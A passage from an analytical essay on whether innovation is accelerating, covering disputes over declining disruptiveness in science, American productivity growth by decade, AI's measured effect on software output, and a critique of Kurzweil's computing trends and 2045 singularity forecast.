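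Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline in disruptiveness to papers with no references. Nobody can cite the references of such a paper, so it gets a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The 2023 study included 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in its averages, but a fault in the plotting software omitted them from a chart. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared. The decline for patents shrank but remained.

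A small share of records can cause such a decline. If 10% of papers score 1 in one decade but only 2% do in a later one, and the rest average 0 in both, the overall average falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Most of these records were also wrong. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers that their database listed without references, and 93 had references in the original document. They concluded that the average fell because record-keeping improved, not because science became less disruptive.

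Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a worse database, with about three times the proportion of papers without references. The critics' database included 456 *For Dummies* guides, 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss and the *Captain Underpants* series. The database behind the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had looked up. It had the references for 45 of them, and the study had excluded the other three.

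Park and colleagues still found a decline when they accepted the critics' conditions. They removed every paper without references from the critics' database and found that average disruptiveness fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical adjustment to the original data, the disruptiveness index fell by 0.082 for papers over the same period and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

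Holst and colleagues had judged a similar result by eye and seen almost no decline. A fall of 0.082 does look nearly flat on a scale from −1 to 1, but most papers score close to 0, so a gain of that size would lift a mid-ranked paper above 93% of the others. This percentile comparison is better evidence than statistical significance, because with more than 22 million papers almost any difference would be statistically significant. On balance the decline seems real, but records without references made it look larger in the original curve.

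The critics also shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations, and the average index still fell. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling barely changes one part of the formula, the number of later papers that cite only the references. When they left that part out, the decline remained with the real citations but vanished with the shuffled ones. They added that nearly 100 studies have found declining disruptiveness, some without using citations, and that a few young fields, including AI, show a rise.

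### More novelty and less disruption

Li and colleagues also found a decline in disruption, in a study of 41 million papers. The share of papers with a disruption index above 0 fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the share of novel papers rose from nearly 20% to over 50%. They call a paper novel if it cites unusual pairs of journals, such as a sociology journal and *Physical Review Letters*. In their view, scientists increasingly apply established ideas to new areas and less often replace them.

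A score above 0 is a low bar for calling a paper disruptive. Only 5% of the papers scored above 0.02, so most of those counted as disruptive scored barely above 0. Li and colleagues found that the number of papers scoring above 0.3 each year stayed about the same for six decades. The share of these highly disruptive papers fell because the total number of papers grew rapidly. This decline therefore depends on dividing by the total number of papers, just as Huebner's result depended on dividing inventions by population.

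Longer reference lists could also explain part of the fall. Li and colleagues found 2,461 papers that existed in two versions, usually a conference paper and a later article. One had 11 references in its first version and 47 in its second. If anyone who cites this work has a 3% chance of also citing any particular item on its list, about 28% of those who cite the first version will also cite at least one of its references, compared with about 76% for the second. The score would change from positive to negative, although the work is much the same.

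In the real pairs, disruption fell as the references became more varied. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that novelty and disruption conflict. The same pattern would appear if the index partly measured how authors write their reference lists. Park and colleagues cite a study of 114 million papers that adjusted for growing numbers of citations and still found a decline, so citing habits probably aren't the whole explanation.

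### Paper counts in the age of AI

In October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals publish them, limited each person to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years.

If the number of papers measured discovery, the pace of science would have doubled since 2024. Some of the increase may well be new knowledge, since AI systems now do real research. But they also make minor results much quicker to write up, and the count includes those too. From October the count also depends on the limit, much as the number of British patents once depended on the fee.

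Measures that adjust for quality can't yet show the recent pace of change, because they need years of later work. In December 2026, a five-year disruption index is complete only for papers published by 2021, and a breakthrough index with a ten-year window only for patents filed by 2016. AI may also distort the text and citations that these measures use. If inventors draft their patents with the same few language models, patents for different inventions will become more similar in wording.

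Li and colleagues expected AI to be good at combining existing ideas and poor at replacing dominant ones. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. This is more than recombination in any ordinary sense, though a proof can answer a question without displacing the surrounding theory. Five-year disruption scores for this year's papers will not be complete until 2031.

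## Productivity growth by decade

Productivity statistics measure how much more an economy produces from the same labour and equipment, so unlike counts of patents and papers, they reflect new ideas only once people use them. In most American estimates, productivity grew fastest at some point between 1920 and the early 1970s, well after Smil's 1880s and before most people had used a computer. Economists disagree about which part of that period was the fastest and how much progress the figures leave out.

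### How growth accounting works

The simplest measure is output per hour of work, or labour productivity. It rises when technology improves, but also when a firm buys more of the machines it already has. Growth accounting removes the effect of the extra machines and labour:

TFP growth = output growth − (a × capital growth) − ((1 − a) × labour growth)

Here a is capital's share of total costs. The formula assumes that each input's share of costs equals its share in producing the output.

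The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the figures for American private businesses outside farming in 2025. Output grew by 2.6%, capital by 2.7% and labour by 1.1%. The labour figure allows for changes in workers' age and education as well as their hours. The bureau's totals imply that a is about 3/8:

2.6 − (3/8 × 2.7) − (5/8 × 1.1) = 2.6 − 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.9

The official figure is 0.8%, because the bureau works with unrounded numbers.

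Economists interpret this remainder as technological progress because people who produce more with the same equipment have presumably found a better way of working. In 1957 Robert Solow estimated that it accounted for seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. However, the remainder also includes everything else the formula leaves out. It rises when workers move from poor farms to productive factories, or when firms grow large enough to produce more cheaply. It falls in a recession, even though technology has not worsened, because idle machines still count as capital.

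Estimated TFP growth also shrinks as economists measure the inputs better. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, allowed more fully for rising education and found that TFP accounted for only about 60% of growth in output per hour between 1899 and 1941. Decades can therefore be compared safely only if the same method is used for all of them.

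### Gordon's special century

Robert Gordon calls the years from 1870 to 1970 a special century in which American life changed more than in any other. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon (2016) attributes this change to a cluster of great inventions in the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. Measured productivity grew fastest between 1920 and 1970.

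| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 1.89 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62 | 0.64 |

After fifty years, the same labour and capital produce about two and a half times as much if productivity grows 1.89% a year, but less than 40% more if it grows 0.64% a year.

Gordon argues that growth slowed because progress became narrower. Since 1970 it has been rapid in entertainment, communication and information, but slow in food, clothing, housing, transport and working conditions. An industry adds to national TFP growth in proportion to its size. If computer makers produce 2% of output and raise their TFP by 20% a year, they add 0.4 percentage points to national TFP growth. TFP growth of 2% a year across half the economy would add 1 percentage point.

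Growth revived between 1994 and 2004, when output per hour rose by 2.26% a year. Gordon attributes this to offices replacing paper, filing cabinets and card catalogues with computers and the internet, a gain he does not expect to be repeated. He forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.20% a year from 2015 to 2040, taking the average of 1.38% from the other years since 1970 and subtracting 0.18 percentage points because education was improving more slowly. He expected innovation to continue at roughly its recent pace.

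In *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870* (1999), Gordon suggested that economists should be explaining the sixty years of fast growth before 1972 rather than the slowdown that followed. Growth after 1972 was slow, as it had been in the late nineteenth century, so perhaps slow growth was normal and the fast years were the exception. A single wave of fast growth makes it harder to justify extending a hyperbolic curve to a singularity, because American technology was far more advanced in 2010 than in 1950, yet TFP was growing more slowly.

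### Field and the 1930s

The economic historian Alexander Field found that productivity growth was fastest during the Great Depression. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) argues that no comparable period in American history saw more technological progress than 1929 to 1941. He acknowledges that he is using "decade" loosely for a twelve-year period.

According to an Econlib review of Field's later book, about as many Americans were working in 1941 as in 1929, with about as much capital, but they produced 33% to 40% more, depending on the price adjustment. Almost all of that growth is therefore in the remainder that labor and capital don't explain. The growth averages 2.4% to 2.8% a year over the twelve years.

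Field's more careful estimate for private businesses outside farming is 2.31% a year, compared with 2.02% from 1919 to 1929 and 1.29% from 1941 to 1948. He took the data from John Kendrick, who had reached the opposite conclusion about the 1920s and 1930s. Kendrick's figures for the whole private economy showed 2% a year in the 1920s but only 1.6% from 1929 to 1937.

Estimates of total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the 1930s differ because they use different end years. TFP falls in a slump and rises in a recovery even if technology stays the same, so Field wanted to compare one peak of the business cycle with another. Unemployment was 3.2% in 1929 but 14.3% in 1937 and 14.6% in 1940, so neither of the later years was a peak. Field used 1941, when unemployment was down to 9.9%. The United States was already rearming, but by the end of that year the government had spent only 2.5% of its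 military total for 1941 to 1945. Field thought this was too little for lessons from arms production to have spread through the economy. After the war, he used the next peak, 1948.

In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) names three main causes of productivity growth in the 1930s: factories finished converting to electric power, companies spent more on research, and governments built roads, bridges, dams and airports. The number of people working in industrial research rose from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940, and their products included nylon. Growth also came from more of the economy than in the 1920s. In *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, Field (2006) calculated that manufacturing supplied 83% of TFP growth from 1919 to 1929 but only 48% from 1929 to 1941. On the railways, much of the improvement came from better organisation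 while the stock of equipment shrank.

Several counts of major innovations, including those by Alfred Kleinknecht and Gerhard Mensch, also peak in the 1930s. Kelly and colleagues identify a second wave of breakthrough patents from about 1920 to 1935. This wave overlaps with Field's period but begins earlier, as one would expect if firms need time to apply inventions.

### War, schooling and spare capacity

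Gordon agrees that productivity rose sharply between 1929 and 1950, but he attributes much of the rise to the New Deal and the Second World War. He argues that unions, higher wages and shorter hours pushed employers to become more efficient in the 1930s. During the war, manufacturers learned by producing in huge quantities, and the number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945.

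Some wartime productivity gains were very large. In one ten-month period, shipyards halved the hours they needed to build a Victory cargo ship. But output per hour in the munitions industries as a whole rose by only about 25% from 1939 to 1944, and Field notes that manufacturing productivity fell during the war as firms switched to unfamiliar products. Crafts (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, also finds Gordon's wartime leap unpersuasive. Most of the gain had come by 1941, which is evidence against the war as the main cause but not against Gordon's argument about wages and unions.

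The more serious challenge to Field concerns education. In 1900, 11% of Americans aged 14 to 17 were in high school, and by 1938, 68% were. Kendrick allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations but not for rising education within each occupation, so his remainder includes some of the effect of schooling. Bakker and colleagues corrected this and measured capital in a way that matches modern official statistics. Their estimate for 1929 to 1941 appears below with official figures for later periods, all for the whole private economy.

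| Period | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1929–1941 | 1.86 |
| 1948–1960 | 1.98 |
| 1960–1973 | 2.21 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.0 |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 1.1 |

On these figures, productivity grew faster in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Field later raised his own estimate by correcting for the unemployment that remained in 1941. He found that each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with TFP about 0.92% lower. Unemployment in 1941 was 6.1 points above its 1948 level, so at full employment TFP would have been about 5.6% higher. Over twelve years, this adds 0.47 points a year, raising his estimate of annual growth from 2.31% to 2.78%.

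Bakker and colleagues reject Field's correction. The unemployment figures count people on government relief jobs as unemployed, and excluding these people lowers the 1941 rate to about 6%. Hourly earnings in manufacturing also rose by 10.6% that year, which suggests that employers were already short of workers. They estimate that only a correction as large as Field's would again make the 1930s the decade with the fastest productivity growth.

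Gordon's own ranking has also changed with his assumptions. In 2000 his unadjusted figures showed faster growth in 1928–50 (1.90%) than in 1950–64 (1.47%). After several adjustments, growth was slightly faster in the later period (1.13%, against 1.05%), mainly because he now assumed that firms had kept old equipment in use for longer during the Depression and the war.

These disputes are over a few tenths of a percentage point, and a change of method can move an estimate by more than that, so the estimates aren't precise enough to establish which decade was fastest. They show a long period of rapid growth that included the Depression, and none of them puts the peak after 1973.

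### The same wave at different dates

The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy during this wave. British TFP never grew by more than 0.8% a year during the Industrial Revolution and the decades after it, according to Bakker and colleagues, whereas American TFP grew by 1.3% a year from 1899 to 1941. The first industrial revolution transformed the world even though its productivity growth was slow by today's standards.

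The fast decades came later in other countries. Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat estimated productivity in 13 advanced countries since 1890 and found one big wave of productivity growth, which reached the United States between the world wars and the other countries after 1945. In those postwar years, Western Europe and Japan were adopting techniques that American firms already used. The economist Xiaodong Zhu estimated that Chinese TFP grew by about 3% a year between 1978 and 2007, faster than American TFP in any of the periods above.

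Rapid TFP growth in a country that is catching up comes mostly from the spread of existing technology, better policies, and the movement of farm workers into industry, not from new invention. Growth slowed in the mid-2000s in the large European economies as well as in the United States, so American policies alone are unlikely to explain the slowdown.

Garrett (2016), in *Long-run evolution of the global economy*, uses an unorthodox model to produce a world figure. He divides each year's world output by the sum of all past output and calls the growth rate of this ratio the innovation rate. It fell from about 4% a year in 1950 to almost zero by about 2010. But if output keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, the ratio settles at a constant and the innovation rate falls to zero. His result therefore suggests that world growth had stopped accelerating, not that innovation had stopped.

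### From the dynamo to the factory

The 1880s, Smil's great decade, hardly appear in the productivity record. In the unadjusted figures that Gordon published in 2000, American TFP grew by only 0.39% a year from 1870 to 1891. The economic historian Paul David explained such delays between invention and productivity growth in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity.

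Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, move materials more easily and put everything in a light, single-storey building. But this required a new factory, and few owners would build one while the old one still made money.

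David found that the spread of these smaller motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing TFP in the 1920s. Bakker and colleagues tested the idea across more of the economy and found less support for electricity as the main force. The industries most closely tied to Gordon's great inventions supplied about 38% of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. Even this share counts all the gains in shops and wholesalers, which ranked 24th of 38 industries for TFP growth but contributed the most because they were so large. With possible benefits to other industries included, the great inventions might explain 55% of growth in the 1930s.

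When an invention takes forty years to raise productivity, TFP can't be used to measure how inventive a decade was until long afterwards. Optimists who expect a J-curve from AI can cite the dynamo as a precedent, but it doesn't show that AI will follow the same course.

### Light, free goods and Mokyr's reply

To calculate real output, statisticians have to separate price rises from improvements in quality. If a new lamp costs the same as the old one but gives twice as much light, the price of light has halved. Statisticians who record no change in price miss this improvement and underestimate the growth of both output and TFP.

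In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus measured how large this error could be. He estimated the price of light itself, rather than the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity. His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a 100-watt filament bulb gives in forty minutes. That much light cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. A conventional price index would have shown the price of lighting rising three- to fivefold, so it would have been wrong by a factor of about 1,000, or 3.6% a year.

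Few products have improved as much as lighting, so the measurement error for the whole economy must be much smaller. If official figures understate growth by one percentage point every year, correcting them raises growth in all decades equally and does not change their ranking. Missed progress can therefore explain the slowdown after 1970 only if statisticians have missed more of it since then.

Gordon thinks output figures used to leave out more of the improvement in living standards than they do now. Infant mortality fell from 22% in 1890 to below 1% after 1950, and output figures do not include the value of those lives. The official consumer price index did not cover cars until 1936, so it missed their early improvement, but after World War II it adjusted carefully for changes in quality. Crafts estimates that including the value of longer lives triples the growth of output per person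 in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950.

Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern University and a winner of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, disagrees. He argues that statisticians designed their measures for an economy of steel and wheat, and that these measures work badly for an economy of information. Search engines, online maps and online encyclopedias are free, so output figures leave out most of their value.

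This is true, but radio and television were also free to households, paid for by advertisers, during Gordon's fast decades. Free internet services also appear to be worth too little to explain the slowdown. Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004. Even generous estimates of the value of these services are only a fraction of that.

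Mokyr also argues that new scientific tools will speed up technological progress. Better instruments, such as the telescope and the microscope, have advanced science, and better science has led to better technology. In reply to the claim that inventors have picked the low-hanging fruit, he says that science builds taller ladders. Computers, gene sequencing and lasers have given today's researchers far better tools than researchers had two generations ago. Past TFP growth can't refute this argument, because the effects of the newest tools are still to come. But tools also improved throughout the slow decades, while each researcher's contribution to growth fell. The new tools will raise TFP growth only if they improve research more than earlier ones did and industry uses the results.

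### The figures for 2025 and 2026

TFP in American private businesses outside farming grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The official figures for 2026 so far cover only output per hour, which swings widely from quarter to quarter. It grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter, as Quartz (2026) reported, and 4.9% in the third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%.

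Output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but longer periods are more informative. Since late 2019 it has risen by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth has recovered from the weak 2010s to an ordinary postwar pace, and nothing in the series yet resembles a singularity.

Gordon's forecast of 1.20% a year now looks too low. If growth from 2015 to 2019 matched it, growth would have to average less than 0.7% a year from now until 2040 for the forecast to come true. The comparison is a little unfair because his figure covers the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity rises slowly.

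It is unclear how much of the recovery is due to AI. Some of it comes from investment. Of the 2.2% rise in output per hour in 2025, growth in capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points, TFP growth 0.8, and changes in the workforce most of the rest. Spending on data centres and software raises output per hour through capital even if firms have not yet learned to use them well.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows how a large productivity gain in one task can produce a smaller gain in the final product. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who were equally active a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would be using the same tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from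 automatic line completion to agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. For example, if a release takes five days of coding and five of review, making coding five times as fast cuts the total from ten days to six, so releases rise by only 67%. Even if coding took no time, releases would at most double.

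The study also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had increased since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after launch had not. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study could not measure software that companies write for their own use, which may provide much of the benefit.

The estimates are also based on tools that are now old. The data on developers end in December 2025, only weeks after the effect on commits rose sharply among early users of the coding agent Claude Code, when Anthropic released a stronger model. If AI takes over reviewing code as well as writing it, releases could start to catch up with the increase in code.

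## Computing costs, adoption times and Kurzweil's forecast

A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, according to Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024. American output per hour rose by less than 50% over the same years. Kurzweil expects the rest of technology to follow computing, but his critics think computing is an exception. He predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a technological singularity in 2045.

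### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology speeds up because people use each generation of tools to build the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. He added that companies spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful, which raises its growth rate. In his account, each method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving, but a new method then replaces it and growth continues.

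Finally, Kurzweil (2005) extended the argument from computing to everything else. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that information technologies would cover all human knowledge and skill within several decades. If biologists can treat genes as a kind of code, for example, medicine should start to improve as quickly as computers do.

His mathematical model covers only computing. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power:

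V = aW

dW/dt = bV = abW

This is exponential growth. If total spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate n, people learn faster:

dW/dt = ab × e^(nt) × W

The percentage growth rate is now ab × e^(nt), which itself rises exponentially. Knowledge and computing power therefore grow double exponentially, but they stay finite at every date. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip that makes the growth rate rise only in a straight line, but the curve Kurzweil fits to his data is a true double exponential.)

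Kurzweil assumes much of what his model is meant to show, because he sets r at 1 in the general growth equation dA/dt = kA^r. If each improvement were harder to find than the one before, r would be below 1, and exponentially rising spending would in the long run produce only ordinary exponential growth.

### The computing record

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. They used five successive kinds of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The curve he fitted was

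log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11

where t is the year. The table shows what this formula implies.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Other researchers have confirmed much of this picture up to about 2000. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. In 2011, Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues examined six long data series on storing, sending and processing information. In all six, they could reject exponential growth at a constant rate, but they could not reject growth with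 shrinking doubling times.

But Nordhaus also found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. This pattern looks more like the result of one great change, the arrival of electronic computers, than of a law that has held since the 1890s.

Since 2001, computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than the double exponential predicted. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said that a dollar now bought 135 billion calculations per second, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The formula had predicted about 80 times as much by 2023. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) finds a similar shortfall, about two orders of magnitude, against the projections in Kurzweil's 2005 book.

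An 11,200-fold gain in eighteen years is one doubling every sixteen months, the figure that Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer* quotes from the new book. Kurzweil put the doubling time at a year in 2001, so by his own numbers doubling has slowed since then. The New Republic's *The Prophet* gives a total gain of 20 quadrillion-fold in 80 years, or one doubling about every eighteen months, so the recent pace is close to the long-run average.

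Kurzweil told Science Friday that his chart was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means ordinary exponential growth. In 2001 he had stressed that the line was surprising because it was not straight. Spending on computing has meanwhile risen enormously, so one would expect a straight line if improvements are getting harder to find.

Even a doubling time of sixteen months may overstate the pace of improvement, because Kurzweil plots the best machine of each period, and the recent ones are specialised AI chips that calculate with less precise numbers. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar, at a fixed level of precision, doubled about every two and a half years.

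### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. After ten doublings it is 1,024 times as high as at the start. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the century's total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

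This overstates the total, because the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. Adding up the progress continuously gives about 14,800 years. Applying the closing rate to the whole decade also reproduces two of his other figures.

| Claim | Kurzweil | Decades at closing rates | Continuous sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress from 2000 to 2100 | About 20,000 years | 20,460 years | 14,800 years |
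| Progress from 1900 to 2000 | About 20 years | 20 years | 14 years |
| Calendar time needed for the next 100 years of progress | 25 years | 25 years | 30 years |

The shortcut makes little difference to the argument. What matters is whether the rate doubles every decade, and of what.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, wrote that people would make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess continues the series by halving each interval. After fifteen steps, twenty years of progress takes under eight hours. The intervals add up to 28 years, so infinite progress would arrive by 2028. But Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which doesn't imply repeated halving. Under that assumption, successive portions of twenty years' progress take about 12.6, 6.6,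 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the series has no finite total. Kurzweil made the mistake easy by giving only two terms, the second half the first.

Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* raises a better objection. If progress doubles every decade, people made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the preceding million years. Slower doubling before 1900 would hardly change this, because on Kurzweil's assumption the pace in 1900 was only a thousandth of the pace in 2000.

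The claim may well be true of the number of calculations that machines perform, but it is absurd when applied to human knowledge or well-being. By the same arithmetic, technology in 2026 would be changing about six times as fast as in 2000, and people would have seen about five times as much progress since 2000 as in the whole twentieth century. That century brought antibiotics, aeroplanes, nuclear power and the computer, and it brought electricity to most American homes.

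Kurzweil also applied the doubling to the economy, writing in 2001 that its underlying growth rate would double about every decade. With such a doubling, according to a passage quoted on Econlib (2005), productivity growth of 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 would become 7% in the next decade and 14% in the decade to 2025. American output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, and grew more slowly in the decade before.

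Kurzweil argues that official statistics miss improvements in quality. In 2001 he cited estimates that the quality of existing goods improved by 1.5% a year, while statisticians allowed for only 0.5%. Adding the missing percentage point to today's growth gives 3.3%, still less than a quarter of 14%.

### How Kurzweil arrives at 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation behind the date. Kurzweil puts the capacity of one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that of all human brains together at about 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much capacity by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which he considered a large enough change to call a singularity.

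At the pace Kurzweil reports for 2005 to 2023, $1,000 will buy only about 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045, and it will not buy the 10²⁶ he forecast for that year until the mid-2070s. More spending can't make up the difference, since companies would have to spend almost ten million times as much as he assumed.

AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil's threshold is arbitrary. He expected each year's new machines to match all human brains by the early 2030s, and he gives no convincing reason why that change would be too small to count. At the actual pace, and with spending of $1 trillion a year, machines would reach this lower threshold in about 2036. They would reach the billionfold threshold forty years later, so the choice of threshold affects the date more than anything in the data.

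In the 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps his forecast date of 2045 but predicts a less extreme change. He says people will connect their brains to computers and gain millions of times their natural computing power. In a statement quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the gain was a billionfold. He calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for a change people can't yet comprehend, and says that growth rates will stay finite.

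Connecting brains to computers is a separate problem. Letters from Prometheus estimates that it would require a few million to a few tens of millions of channels. Neuralink's first human implant, in 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. That number would have to double about every nineteen months to reach ten million by 2045. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s.

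The forecast for 2029 has held up much better. Kurzweil first made it in 1999, and he told Science Friday that experts at a Stanford conference about it had estimated, on average, that such machines would take a hundred years. AI systems now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass as human by 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests. The bet requires a stricter test, in which three judges each question every candidate for two hours. Kurzweil's broader prediction, that AI will do everything any human can, also includes physical work, where machines lag behind people.

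Even if Kurzweil wins, his reasoning will have been partly wrong. He expected engineers to get the software for intelligence by scanning the brain, eventually with microscopic robots travelling through its blood vessels. Companies instead trained language models on enormous amounts of text.

Letters from Prometheus reports that volunteers on the website LessWrong have checked Kurzweil's other predictions. They judged 42% of 172 predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 to be true and 46% false. For 2019, they judged 24% of 105 predictions true and 67% false. Many of the predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction but too early with the date.

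### Whether a new S-curve always takes over

Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them. Nanotubes have not replaced silicon, but computing kept getting cheaper because engineers found other improvements, including chips that do many calculations at once. This supports his view that new methods tend to appear, but it doesn't show that he could predict which ones.

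Outside computing, the handover from one technology to the next is less reliable. Grace (2020) describes how AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps and found ten events that each brought more than a century's progress at the earlier rate. For example, chemical explosives became about four times as powerful per kilogram over a thousand years, but the first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful per kilogram as the best of them. About 14% of all progress in the trends came from jumps of this size. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the team looked for trends likely to contain jumps.

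Some of the jumps are handovers of the kind Kurzweil describes. Aeroplanes were improving faster than ships, but at first they lacked the range to cross the Atlantic. The first non-stop flight across it, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. In other trends, no successor appeared for a very long time. Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from about 13 metres to 146 metres with five pyramids in roughly a century, and nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

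Grace also saw no obvious rise in the frequency of jumps since 1800, and seven of the nine clearest cases since 1900 happened by 1960.

The same search found that the size of the British navy's largest warships followed something close to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, though no such singularity occurred. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola.

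By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. It never filled its holds, and when a rock tore its hull, it was too big for the usual repair docks. Customer demand and harbour facilities limited ship size, and the earlier figures for ship size showed no sign of these limits.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, accept Kurzweil's picture of successive S-curves but reach the opposite conclusion. They fitted a sum of logistic curves to the number of well-known AI systems developed since 1950. In their fit, the present wave grows fastest around 2024 and declines around 2035 to 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. Their data end in 2023, so the entire slowdown is extrapolated, as it is in Huebner's forecast. A sum of curves fitted to past data includes only waves that have already begun,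 whereas Kurzweil's argument is about the next one.

### Speed in one technology and speed in all

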